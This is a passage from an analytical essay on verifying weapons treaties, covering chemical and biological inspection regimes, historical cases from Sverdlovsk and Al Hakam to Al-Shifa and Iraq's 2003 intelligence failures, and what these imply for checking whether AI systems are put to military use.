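A clean result supports only the conclusion that the site's records matched its declaration for the years inspectors checked, and that they found no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals in the places they visited. Inspectors can support this conclusion much better with four days and three years of accounts than with one day and a single year's production total. Five days' notice also gives a dishonest manager time to hide evidence, although rewriting a year of invoices is harder than moving a drum of chemicals.

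A chemical weapons inspection does not directly establish a plant's purpose. The treaty's legal definition covers any chemical that somebody intends as a weapon, but inspectors mostly test for listed ones. At facilities in the treaty's "other" category, they look in particular for Schedule 1 chemicals, so a plant making an unlisted poison for an army could in principle pass while breaking the treaty. It would also be hard to object to a company that makes exactly what it declares while its owners privately plan to convert the plant in a war.

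Inspectors also can't learn anything about an undeclared site from a clean result at another site. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, but it selected the sites from those that governments had declared.

Syria shows how large the gap can be. It joined the convention in October 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared weapons, but it could never verify that the declaration was complete. It also documented numerous uses of chemical weapons in Syria after the country joined, and in some cases identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible. The OPCW judged that the former government continually tried, and failed, to mislead it about the extent of the programme. The inspectors were right to distrust the declaration, but they did not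 know where the missing weapons were. They began a new search with the help of the Syrian authorities only after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

That work also needs money. On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new head, told governments that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The shortfall is largely due to unpaid American contributions, and the OPCW may have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria.

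### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, including at undeclared sites. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. A large team may then work there around the clock for up to 84 hours. Only a vote against the inspection by three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it.

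No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Governments have preferred other kinds of mission. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists operations over the past decade in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain, all concerning the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals as weapons. Most such missions begin when there is already a victim or a contaminated place to examine. A challenge inspection could catch a programme before anyone got hurt, but the accuser would have much less evidence.

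The risks to the accuser may explain why no government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government making the request has to name a site, which can expose the source of its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect can cite the result in its defense. The accuser may also expect a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return. These explanations are inferences, because governments do not publish their reasons for not requesting inspections. The lack of requests is also consistent with the threat of inspection having deterred some cheating.

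The OPCW trains for challenge inspections, in which a team has only hours to get to a site, but some of its members have not made the necessary arrangements. As of 31 May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not designated an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about the radio frequencies they could use.

### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Governments have agreed to send one another annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody visits the laboratories to check these declarations, and a government that sends nothing faces no penalty.

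A government that suspects a violation can ask for consultations. Cuba did so over its crop pest, and the resulting meeting in 1997 reached no definite conclusion. A government can also complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Neither procedure gives inspectors a right to enter a laboratory.

The difference from chemical weapons is partly biological and partly political. Microbes reproduce, so someone can grow a large stock from a small sample, and a mass balance means much less than it does for a chemical. Experts began studying possible verification measures in the early 1990s, and governments then spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol with declarations and visits. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial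 secrets at risk.

Formal work on verification largely stopped for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification back on the agenda. Its ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with most of a draft report settled. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed the whole section on confidence-building measures and nearly all the points on compliance and verification, but the latter points only described what future discussions might cover.

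The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In a video message on the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Delegates had not yet agreed on the report when the session opened. The draft recommendations include a body to assess new science, measures to improve international cooperation, and a path towards stronger verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

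If negotiators in Geneva agreed on the report, a review conference would still have to adopt it in 2027, and inspectors would still be a long way off. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, found it hard to see what the 2027 conference could achieve in that case, since many governments would not want to pay for four more years of talks. Some individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thought the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

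### Scoring laboratories

Bijl and colleagues want to make the biological convention's definition usable without requiring anyone to prove hostile intent. Their INTENT framework would assess each research or production facility on four indicators:

- **Technical risk** concerns dangerous agents that a facility has no good reason to hold or make, and inadequate containment.
- **Executive oversight** covers leadership, training and whether a biosafety committee exists.
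- **Negligence** covers missing safety plans, poor documentation, and failures to vet staff or assess whether research could be misused.
- **Transparency** covers hidden protocols, vague research aims and refusals to accept audits or peer review.

Assessors would score each indicator from 1 to 4 and could average the scores to assign the facility a tier. A Tier 1 facility is open and well run. A Tier 2 facility is probably doing peaceful work but has inadequate safety and security practices. A Tier 3 facility has clear violations of safety norms, concealed research or unexplained activities that pose a credible risk. A Tier 4 facility shows strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify a formal investigation.

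The averaging does not work well. A laboratory with an excellent committee, complete paperwork and a friendly attitude to auditors might also hold a large stock of a dangerous agent that it cannot explain. It would score 4 for technical risk and 1 on each of the other three indicators, for an average of 1.75. A slightly careless university laboratory that scores 2 on every indicator averages 2, so the framework would rank it as more worrying.

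Averaging the findings is a serious problem because it lets good management offset an unexplained stock. The unexplained stock is the finding closest to the convention's test, which is whether types and quantities have a peaceful justification. A state that wanted to disguise a programme could exploit averaging fairly easily by appointing a committee, training staff and filling in forms, even if it found the stock hard to justify.

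Using the worst score instead of the average would catch the laboratory with the unexplained stock, but it would also produce more false alarms. If assessors wrongly gave a 4 on any one indicator 5 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, nearly one in five innocent facilities would receive at least one. A better rule might be to publish all four scores and let an unexplained agent or quantity prompt questions, whatever the other three scores were. Bijl and colleagues write only that scores "can be averaged", so their framework could allow this.

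The framework also assumes that missing safety measures can imply intent. This inference is weaker than it may seem, because a badly run laboratory and a secret weapons laboratory could both lack a proper safety plan, and badly run laboratories are surely much more common. A weapons programme's managers also have good reasons to take safety seriously, since an accident could kill their staff and attract attention. Bad practice is therefore a reason to worry about accidents, but not a reliable sign of weapons work. Concealment is somewhat more informative, although companies routinely hide research from competitors.

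Bijl and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They accept that combining safety and security can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations, and that poorer countries would need help to meet the standards. Despite the framework's name, its tiers measure risk. In the framework's defence, a dangerous laboratory deserves attention whatever its owners intend, and a government may admit auditors who come to discuss safety when it would turn away auditors looking for weapons.

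They also hope that a graded scale would be less provocative than a verdict of guilty or innocent, because a poor grade would not directly accuse a country of developing weapons. The OPCW's experience gives some reason to doubt this, because other governments treat its "uncertainty" findings as a sign of cheating even though they are not formal accusations. The framework would also need trained auditors, data systems and agreed procedures, none of which the biological convention has.

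### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea to borrow is that inspectors can test a stated purpose without having to establish a secret one. The imaginary livestock laboratory from earlier claims to count cattle. An inspector could ask what types of images it holds, how many, who supplied them and who pays for the results. The inspector could also check the staff, since a livestock project would presumably employ someone with expertise in cattle and would struggle to explain a team of former missile engineers. Any one of these details might have an innocent explanation, but a false account of the laboratory's purpose would have to fit all of them.

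Measuring quantities helps much less with software. A mass balance works for chemicals because if seven tonnes of precursor go to a weapons plant, they are missing from the warehouse. But an engineer can copy a trained model to a military network without removing the original, which leaves no gap in the accounts. In this respect software is more like microbes than chemicals, and it is even easier to copy.

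Computing time is the closest equivalent in AI to a quantity of precursor chemical. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. An inspector could compare that total with the declared jobs and idle time, and ask about any unexplained hours. But even if every hour were accounted for, the operator could have labelled some jobs falsely. A late military adaptation of a civilian model might also use too few hours to stand out.

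Managed access would also have to be adapted for AI. A chemical company can reasonably log off its computers to protect its secrets, because the inspectors have come to see tanks and pipes. In an AI laboratory, logging off would hide most of what the inspectors had come to see, so they would need a way to examine particular data or records while the rest stayed hidden.

An AI agreement would also have to specify which purposes it prohibited. A ban on all military purposes would be too broad for most governments, which openly buy AI for their armed forces. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention allows armies to use toxic chemicals for purposes unrelated to chemical weapons. A rule against one use, such as selecting human targets without a person's approval, would give inspectors a specific claim to test. They could keep a separate list of things to look for, such as labelled images of soldiers,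 and update it as the technology changed without renegotiating the ban.

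## Weapons programmes that passed as civilian work

The Soviet Union was one of three governments formally responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention, and it violated the treaty for about twenty years. Because the convention had no inspectors, the Soviet government needed only a civilian cover story that outsiders could not easily disprove. Iraq kept up a civilian cover story for almost four years even though UN inspectors were visiting its main biological weapons plant. In the 1930s, Germany built bombers that it could also present to the public as airliners.

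### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. *Biopreparat*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists, describes some forty sites whose staff split about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes. Much of the cover story was therefore true, and a foreign visitor could have met many scientists who were doing the medical work Biopreparat claimed to do.

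The armed forces also had their own biological laboratories, including one at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, Science, 1994) reports that anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the United States suggested a military accident, the Soviet news agency Tass replied in March 1980 with an article called "A Germ of Lying". American intelligence analysts quickly rejected the meat explanation, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

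Some Western scientists thought the Soviet explanation might be true. The best known was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to help with the case. He gave his reasons in Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Soviet journals had published convincing details, including the story of a woman who broke the law by dumping her infected cow in a well. The timing also seemed to fit. According to textbooks, people fell ill five to seven days after exposure, but new cases had kept appearing for six weeks. Bad meat stored in refrigerators could have kept infecting people over that time, while a cloud of germs would have quickly blown away.

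Meselson had also noticed that four of the villages with sick animals lay in a straight line. He thought a highway might explain it.

In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented figures for 96 cases, 79 of which they attributed to eating infected meat. Meselson and three of his later co-authors thought the doctors' case was plausible but needed more evidence. Critics called Meselson an apologist for the Soviets. He told PBS that he had never denied that an offensive programme existed, and had said only that the meat explanation was plausible and that Moscow should let independent scientists in.

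This is a reasonable defence, and Meselson spent much of the 1980s trying to get to Sverdlovsk. But the Soviet authorities controlled nearly all the evidence he had. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the fact that the story fit the remaining evidence did little to support it. People in the city could judge it better. Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, said that he and his colleagues "all understood that this was utter nonsense", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. They still spent months seizing and testing meat.

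A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed the larger secret. He ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that was nominally developing vaccines and ways to protect crops, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. He defected to Britain in October 1989, according to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), or in March, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016).

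British intelligence had suspected a programme for years, despite much scepticism from academics. Christopher Davis, then on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, said in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that analysts already knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about weapons. Pasechnik told them how large the programme was and that part of it was strategic, meaning it could decide the outcome of a whole war. In 1992 a second senior insider, Biopreparat's former deputy head Ken Alibek, moved to the United States.

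Soviet officials kept to the story after Pasechnik left. Hoffman's documents show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict the country's past statements that it had never had biological weapons, and the diplomats backed down. In May the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still had "We have no biological weapons" in his talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart.

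After long negotiations, which gave their hosts plenty of time to prepare, a small British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Davis recalled "squeaky clean" laboratories, long speeches that used up the schedule, and a rule that only the hosts could take photographs. At one site the team entered a dark steel test chamber, where the light supposedly did not work. When Davis took a colleague's torch, one of the hosts grabbed his hand and held it for some minutes. The inside of the steel door was badly dented. Davis thought explosive tests had caused the dents, but the hosts said the door had fitted poorly and workmen had hammered it.

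The visitors left more suspicious than they arrived, but they probably could not have made the case from the visits alone. Pasechnik's information had helped them to know where to go and what to ask. If the Soviets could not pass something off as civilian, they could also call it permitted research on protection against germ weapons, which sometimes needs test chambers too. On 6 February 1991 President George Bush formally reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had an active offensive programme, a finding that Meselson later quoted.

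Independent scientists reached Sverdlovsk only in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had just said that military work had caused the outbreak. He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee then expressed doubt. Meselson and colleagues did not have the hospital records, so they worked from a list of the dead the government had drawn up to compensate families. They also used gravestones, notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives.

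The interviewers mainly wanted to know where each patient had been in the first week of April 1979. The team mapped 66 patients, and 60 of them fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Nine patients had seemed not to fit because they lived and worked outside the strip, but five of them had attended army reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base next to Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

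Weather records from the local airport pointed to 2 April, when the wind blew along that line for most of the day. During the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of reports. Cases caused by infected meat would not line up with the wind, so this match was much better evidence of the cause than the long run of cases that had seemed to favour meat. If everyone breathed in the germs on 2 April, some victims took six weeks to fall ill. The textbook incubation period was based on very few human cases.

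The study traced the germs to Compound 19 but did not establish what people there were using them for. Officials at the site said they had been working on a better vaccine, and Meselson and colleagues wrote that the compound's activities were still not known. Most of what outsiders know about the purpose of the wider programme still comes from people who worked in it. Zilinskas notes that the official documents from the time are still classified, and that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions.

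### Al Hakam

Iraq took more care than the Soviets to hide the construction of its biological weapons plant, Al Hakam. Foreign contractors had helped build Iraq's chemical weapons complex, which exposed what that site was for. Iraq built Al Hakam in the desert between March and December 1988 without foreign companies, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), an account by the UN's own inspectors. Other Iraqi organisations ordered the equipment. Because of this secrecy, nobody had identified the plant by the 1991 Gulf War, so the coalition did not bomb it.

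After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created UNSCOM to check that it did. Iraq said Al Hakam was a civilian plant that would make protein for chicken feed, and later biopesticide, a natural insecticide for crops. The samples Iraq showed inspectors were professionally made, according to an article from the Middle East Policy Council.

The inspectors who first visited in September 1991 noticed that air defence units surrounded the plant. Some structures resembled bunkers, and the plant's areas were far apart. It was built very quickly, and the economic case for making chicken feed there was weak. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* adds that inspectors saw only three scrawny chickens, and that the fermentation tanks were far smaller than any feed producer would normally use.

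Inspectors still disagreed about whether Al Hakam was a weapons plant. A laboratory tested several samples from the equipment and found nothing. French and Russian inspectors pointed out that the site lacked the ventilation and containment that would protect workers in a weapons plant. According to CBW Events, a 1994 inspection report concluded that the site could not be used to produce biological weapons, which infuriated some members of the team. Intelligence from other governments led inspectors to various suspected sites, but not to Al Hakam, and none of those sites proved to have been part of the programme.

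The missing ventilation at Al Hakam misled people because they expected Iraq to build a weapons plant the way they would have. Jonathan Tucker, an American member of a 1995 inspection team, thought Iraq had deliberately left it out to avoid suspicion. The Iraqis later said they had accepted a moderate risk. Export records then showed that Iraq had ordered a powerful ventilator for the plant and never installed it. The order weakens Tucker's theory, unless Iraq's plans had changed, but it also refuted the argument that a plant without such a ventilator must be innocent.

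UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, asked every UN member for records of any dual-use equipment sold to Iraq. The records showed that Iraq had bought large amounts of growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow microbes. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for the medium, much like the mass balance that chemical inspectors use.

Iraq said that the growth medium was for hospitals, which use it to diagnose infections. According to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's digest of UN reports, one Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone, while all the country's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. That was about a 195-year supply of a product that the manufacturer guaranteed for at most five years.

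The type and packaging were also wrong for hospital use. Hospitals buy growth medium in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened, but this shipment arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It also left out the kinds that hospitals use most. Iraq called the shipment a one-off mistake. Inspectors searched the country and could account for only 22 of 42 tons, according to The Christian Science Monitor. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* reports that Iraq forged the documents it produced to explain the rest. It also says the evidence persuaded at least two Security Council members that had begun pressing for an end to trade sanctions that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

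The biotechnology team from Salman Pak, a site Iraq had admitted using for military research, had moved to Al Hakam together. Inspectors found that the biopesticide lacked the crystals that kill insects and would have drifted away from the fields it was meant to protect. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, later heard from several sources that the pesticide work had been a cover for the plant.

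UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995. Iraq denied everything, and in March it declared that its entire programme had consisted of ten people doing defensive research. On 1 July it admitted making biological agents at Al Hakam, but not putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

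The accounts had therefore already exposed Al Hakam before Kamel defected. His defection led Iraq to disclose what they had not shown, including two more civilian sites. One was a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant that a foreign company had built for genuine civilian use. Inspectors visited it repeatedly from 1991 to 1995 and judged it legitimate because they saw no changes to the original design. The design was indeed unchanged, because the weapons programme had used the plant only briefly in 1990 and needed only minor adjustments, including a few brick walls.

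UNMOVIC concluded from Al Hakam that the inspection team, whose members were experts on biological weapons, had also needed somebody who knew how to run an animal feed business. Such a person could have said whether the plant's design, staff and budget suited its supposed product.

### Airliners with bomb bays

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force after the First World War, but it could still have airlines. From 1922 the Allies tried to separate military aircraft from civilian ones with performance limits. An aircraft that flew too fast or too high, or carried too much, counted as military. Airlines also wanted faster and larger aircraft, and an agreement in Paris ended the limits in 1926.

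The Heinkel He 111 is the best example among the aircraft cited as disguised bombers. Around 1934 the German air ministry asked Heinkel and Junkers for a twin-engined aircraft to serve as both a fast airliner and a medium bomber. Heinkel's first prototype flew in February 1935, and passenger versions followed. Germany showed one to the press in Berlin in January 1936. It carried ten people, four of them in a smoking compartment in the space meant for the bombs. Lufthansa flew only a handful of the passenger versions.

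The Junkers design, the Ju 86, was also both a bomber and an airliner, but its civilian use was more substantial, since airlines in Switzerland and South Africa bought it.

The best-known story, about the Dornier Do 17, is also the least reliable. In the traditional version, Lufthansa wanted a fast mail plane that could carry a few passengers but rejected the Do 17 because people could hardly squeeze into its thin fuselage, and a pilot later suggested that it would make a good bomber. Historians who have checked the official orders doubt this. The army's weapons office was behind the original request in 1932, and by the end of 1933 the air ministry was ordering a version with "special equipment", which meant bombs. If the traditional story were true, the Do 17 would be a case of latent capability rather than deception.

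The Junkers Ju 52 and the Focke-Wulf Fw 200 Condor don't belong on the list, because they began as airliners and the air force adapted them later.

The civilian disguise gained Germany time and hid some details, but foreign governments still knew that it was rearming. In November 1934 Winston Churchill and British ministers argued in the House of Commons about how big Germany's illegal air force already was. Nobody had to infer its existence from the design of an aircraft, because Germany announced the Luftwaffe in March 1935, ten months before it showed off the He 111's smoking compartment. By 1937 He 111s and Do 17s were bombing towns in Spain.

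Of the three cases, the aircraft are the closest to a civilian AI product with a military design behind it, because the civilian and military versions shared most of their engineering and the civilian version worked. But the aircraft had at least one clue that a visitor could see, which was the odd placement of four passengers.

### Whether AI would leave the same traces

All three programmes eventually became public. Any that stayed secret are missing from the record, so the signs that worked here may be less reliable than they seem.

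Growth medium was unusually useful to count. Iraq had to import it, so foreign suppliers and governments held records that Iraq could not alter. Anyone could estimate how much hospitals needed, and because the medium spoiled, Iraq could not credibly claim to be stocking up. Iraq's imports failed the treaty's test on both type and quantity.

AI chips share only the first of these advantages. Their makers keep sales records, although a buyer can go through middlemen or rent computing abroad. Nobody can say how much computing a software company reasonably needs, and one with ten times what it needs can claim that it expects to grow. Unlike growth medium, chips are also not used up by a training run.

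Labelled data may be better to count when the military system is narrow. If the imaginary livestock laboratory paid an outside firm to label 600,000 aerial images but used only 50,000 to count cattle, it would have to explain the other 550,000 on the firm's invoices. A careful laboratory would avoid this by labelling the images itself or generating them with software. Drones wrecked in testing would be harder to hide, because they do get used up and a cattle-counting project should lose few. Even then, a gap in the accounts is only a reason to ask questions. In 2003 governments took the remaining gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of weapons that no longer existed.

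Two weapons programmes that passed as civilian work were given away by features that no customer would pay for. One had an insecticide that did not kill insects, and the other had an airliner with seats in its bomb bay. Such features are useful evidence because they make the civilian product worse in order to suit the military one, and somebody has to explain why a business would accept that. An AI product attached to hardware could have similar features. For example, a crop-spraying drone might have mounting points that its tank does not use, or an expensive processor for tracking fast vehicles even though it only sprays crops. A general language model would probably have no such features.

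The absence of features expected in a weapons programme is weaker evidence than their presence. Inspectors nearly cleared Al Hakam because it lacked the ventilation they expected. An analyst could make the same mistake with an AI company that has no guards, secure building or military-grade computers, because the company may simply be doing military work cheaply.

Insiders can explain what a programme is for, which is hard to infer from a material balance or a dented door. They would matter even more for software, which leaves less evidence for outsiders to find. AI engineers also change jobs often, and one could take a copy of the project's instructions or its list of targets. That would give investigators something to check, as Pasechnik's account did for the visitors in 1991.

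But it may take a long time for an insider to come forward. The Soviet programme, including Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people, and it was 16 years before a senior one reached the West. A team of twenty adapting a finished commercial model for military use would have far fewer potential defectors, and the hundreds of people who built the original model might know nothing about the military work. Even inside the Soviet programme, nobody directly told one defector why the government was setting up his Leningrad institute, according to The Spectator (1993). He worked out its aims from top-secret documents that came across his desk.

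## Civilian work that was mistaken for weapons work

Governments that have missed one weapons programme try hard not to miss the next, which makes false alarms more likely. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan because officials believed it was helping al-Qaeda obtain nerve gas. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly over weapons Iraq no longer had.

### The soil sample from Al-Shifa

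On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the US Navy fired cruise missiles at terrorist camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The strike on the factory killed a guard.

The main physical evidence against the factory was soil that a CIA operative had collected nearby. It contained EMPTA, a chemical that forms near the end of one method of making the nerve agent VX. The CIA concluded that only VX production could explain so much of it. Officials also linked the factory to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. They believed that the factory was part of Sudan's government-run Military Industrial Corporation and that he had helped to finance the corporation.

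A senior intelligence official told reporters that the factory produced the chemical, but the sample showed only that the chemical was in the soil. The case against the factory also needed separate evidence that the chemical had come from inside it, that somebody had made or stored it there for a weapon, and that al-Qaeda stood to benefit.

Officials gave too little thought to whether Al-Shifa was simply a medicine factory. The CIA knew that it made medicines, but President Clinton's national security adviser and cabinet did not, and had been calling it a chemical plant. According to press reports collected by the researcher Michael Barletta, the factory employed more than 300 people and supplied over half of Sudan's pharmaceuticals. It could still have hidden a small amount of chemicals for weapons, but the people choosing the target should have known these facts.

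Benjamin and Simon, who had worked on Clinton's National Security Council staff, defended the strike in The New York Review of Books in December 2001. They argued that a soil sample collected by a spy cannot meet a court's standards of proof, and that the government could not reveal more without exposing its sources. They also pointed to Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaeda defector who had testified that the group was helping Sudan's government to make chemical weapons in Khartoum. But al-Fadl was describing a site a few miles from Al-Shifa, and he had visited it in 1993 or early 1994, about three years before Al-Shifa opened. Benjamin and Simon thought that both sites were probably involved. His testimony is decent evidence that al-Qaeda wanted chemical weapons, but weak evidence about Al-Shifa itself.

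Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, made a better argument. Samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain EMPTA, and Pillar knew of no plausible innocent reason for it to be at Al-Shifa. The negative samples make it less likely that the chemical was common in Sudanese soil or that the laboratory reported it in every sample. But Pillar also wrote that the intelligence did not show what role, if any, the factory had played in making VX.

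Outsiders had little chance to check the evidence. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that officials would say almost nothing about the sample, which the operative had supposedly collected two months before the attack. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample could therefore show only that the chemical had been present months earlier. The journalist Roy Gutman, in a passage reproduced on the website 911plus, wrote that the soil came from across the road and that the State Department's own intelligence bureau strongly doubted the evidence. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* reported that some experts also disputed the government's claims about EMPTA.

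The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, reported that investigators from Kroll Associates found no secret activity at the factory and no more security than at any other chemical plant. Kroll was gathering evidence for the factory's owner, Salah Idris, who had an interest in that result. Light security is also weak evidence that a plant is civilian, as Iraq's poorly ventilated germ plant at Al Hakam had shown. Idris also sued the US Treasury, which had frozen his assets. The Treasury released them, and officials said this was to avoid disclosing intelligence in court.

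Al-Shifa was probably a false alarm, although the public evidence is inconclusive. Even if the CIA identified the chemical correctly, it could have been wrong to link the factory to chemical weapons.

### Tubes that fitted a rocket

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The presidential WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq found these assessments "all wrong". After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group had found no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991, no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

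The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them, made from a high-strength alloy. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as the rocket tubes Iraq had used in 1996. The CIA had therefore mistaken one kind of weapons work for another, but the rockets would not have been a reason to go to war.

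Support from the Army's rocket specialists made the CIA more confident. The specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them within the government in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected this because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

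Every agency agreed that the tubes Iraq was seeking could be used in a centrifuge. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) notes that people confused this with the much stronger claim that Iraq had bought them for that purpose. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that the tubes would have been a poor choice. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run so many.

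The CIA also thought that Iraq's specifications were too precise for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group later found that earlier rockets had been inaccurate, and that engineers working for an intimidating boss had tightened the specifications in the hope of fixing this. That did not fully explain why Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while it tried to buy better ones abroad. The group attributed this inconsistency largely to bureaucracy and fear.

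### One engineer and almost 100 reports

The biological judgement relied on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, but they passed on what he said. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. It did not try to check whether he was reliable, because it regarded itself as a "conduit" and expected analysts to judge the content.

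The analysts found his technical detail convincing. American contractors built a version of the design, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* quotes the result as "it works". This showed that somebody could build such a laboratory, but not whether Iraq had built one.

Three other sources each gave one report that seemed to confirm Curveball's story. The CIA had already judged one of them to be a fabricator, and the Pentagon had issued a warning about him in May 2002. But nobody withdrew his report, so analysts used it again in the October estimate. Another source took back his story a year later. The commission found that virtually all the intelligence on mobile laboratories came from Curveball, who had made it up. In 2003, troops captured two trailers that the CIA first took for the laboratories he had described, but they were almost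 certainly for producing hydrogen.

When agencies disguise their sources, analysts can easily mistake several reports from the same person for separate confirmation. According to Jervis, analysts received only a generic description of each source, which could change from one report to the next, so they thought they had more sources than they did. The President's daily intelligence briefing made this worse, since a series of articles on one topic looked like growing evidence even if every article drew on the same man.

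Analysts also reasoned in a circle. They thought Curveball was reliable because his reports fitted what they already believed, and the reports then made them surer of those beliefs. His reports may have fitted so well because he had looked up Iraq's weapons on the internet.

Doubts about Curveball spread less easily than his reports. A CIA officer told the commission of warning the agency's director, George Tenet, against relying on him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case for war to the United Nations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the officer recalled Tenet answering "yeah, yeah" and saying he was exhausted. Tenet did not remember the warning. After the invasion, the CIA moved two analysts out of their jobs when they questioned Curveball's reliability (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

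### When finding nothing looked like concealment

American analysts had good reason to expect deception. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one. Iraq then spent years lying to inspectors about its germ weapons, and the analysts resolved not to underestimate it again.

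Analysts therefore treated Iraqi concealment as a fact instead of testing it. They called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets a "cover story". When satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories took, analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to fool them. UN inspectors had searched for the laboratories for years without success, which a CIA memo described as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

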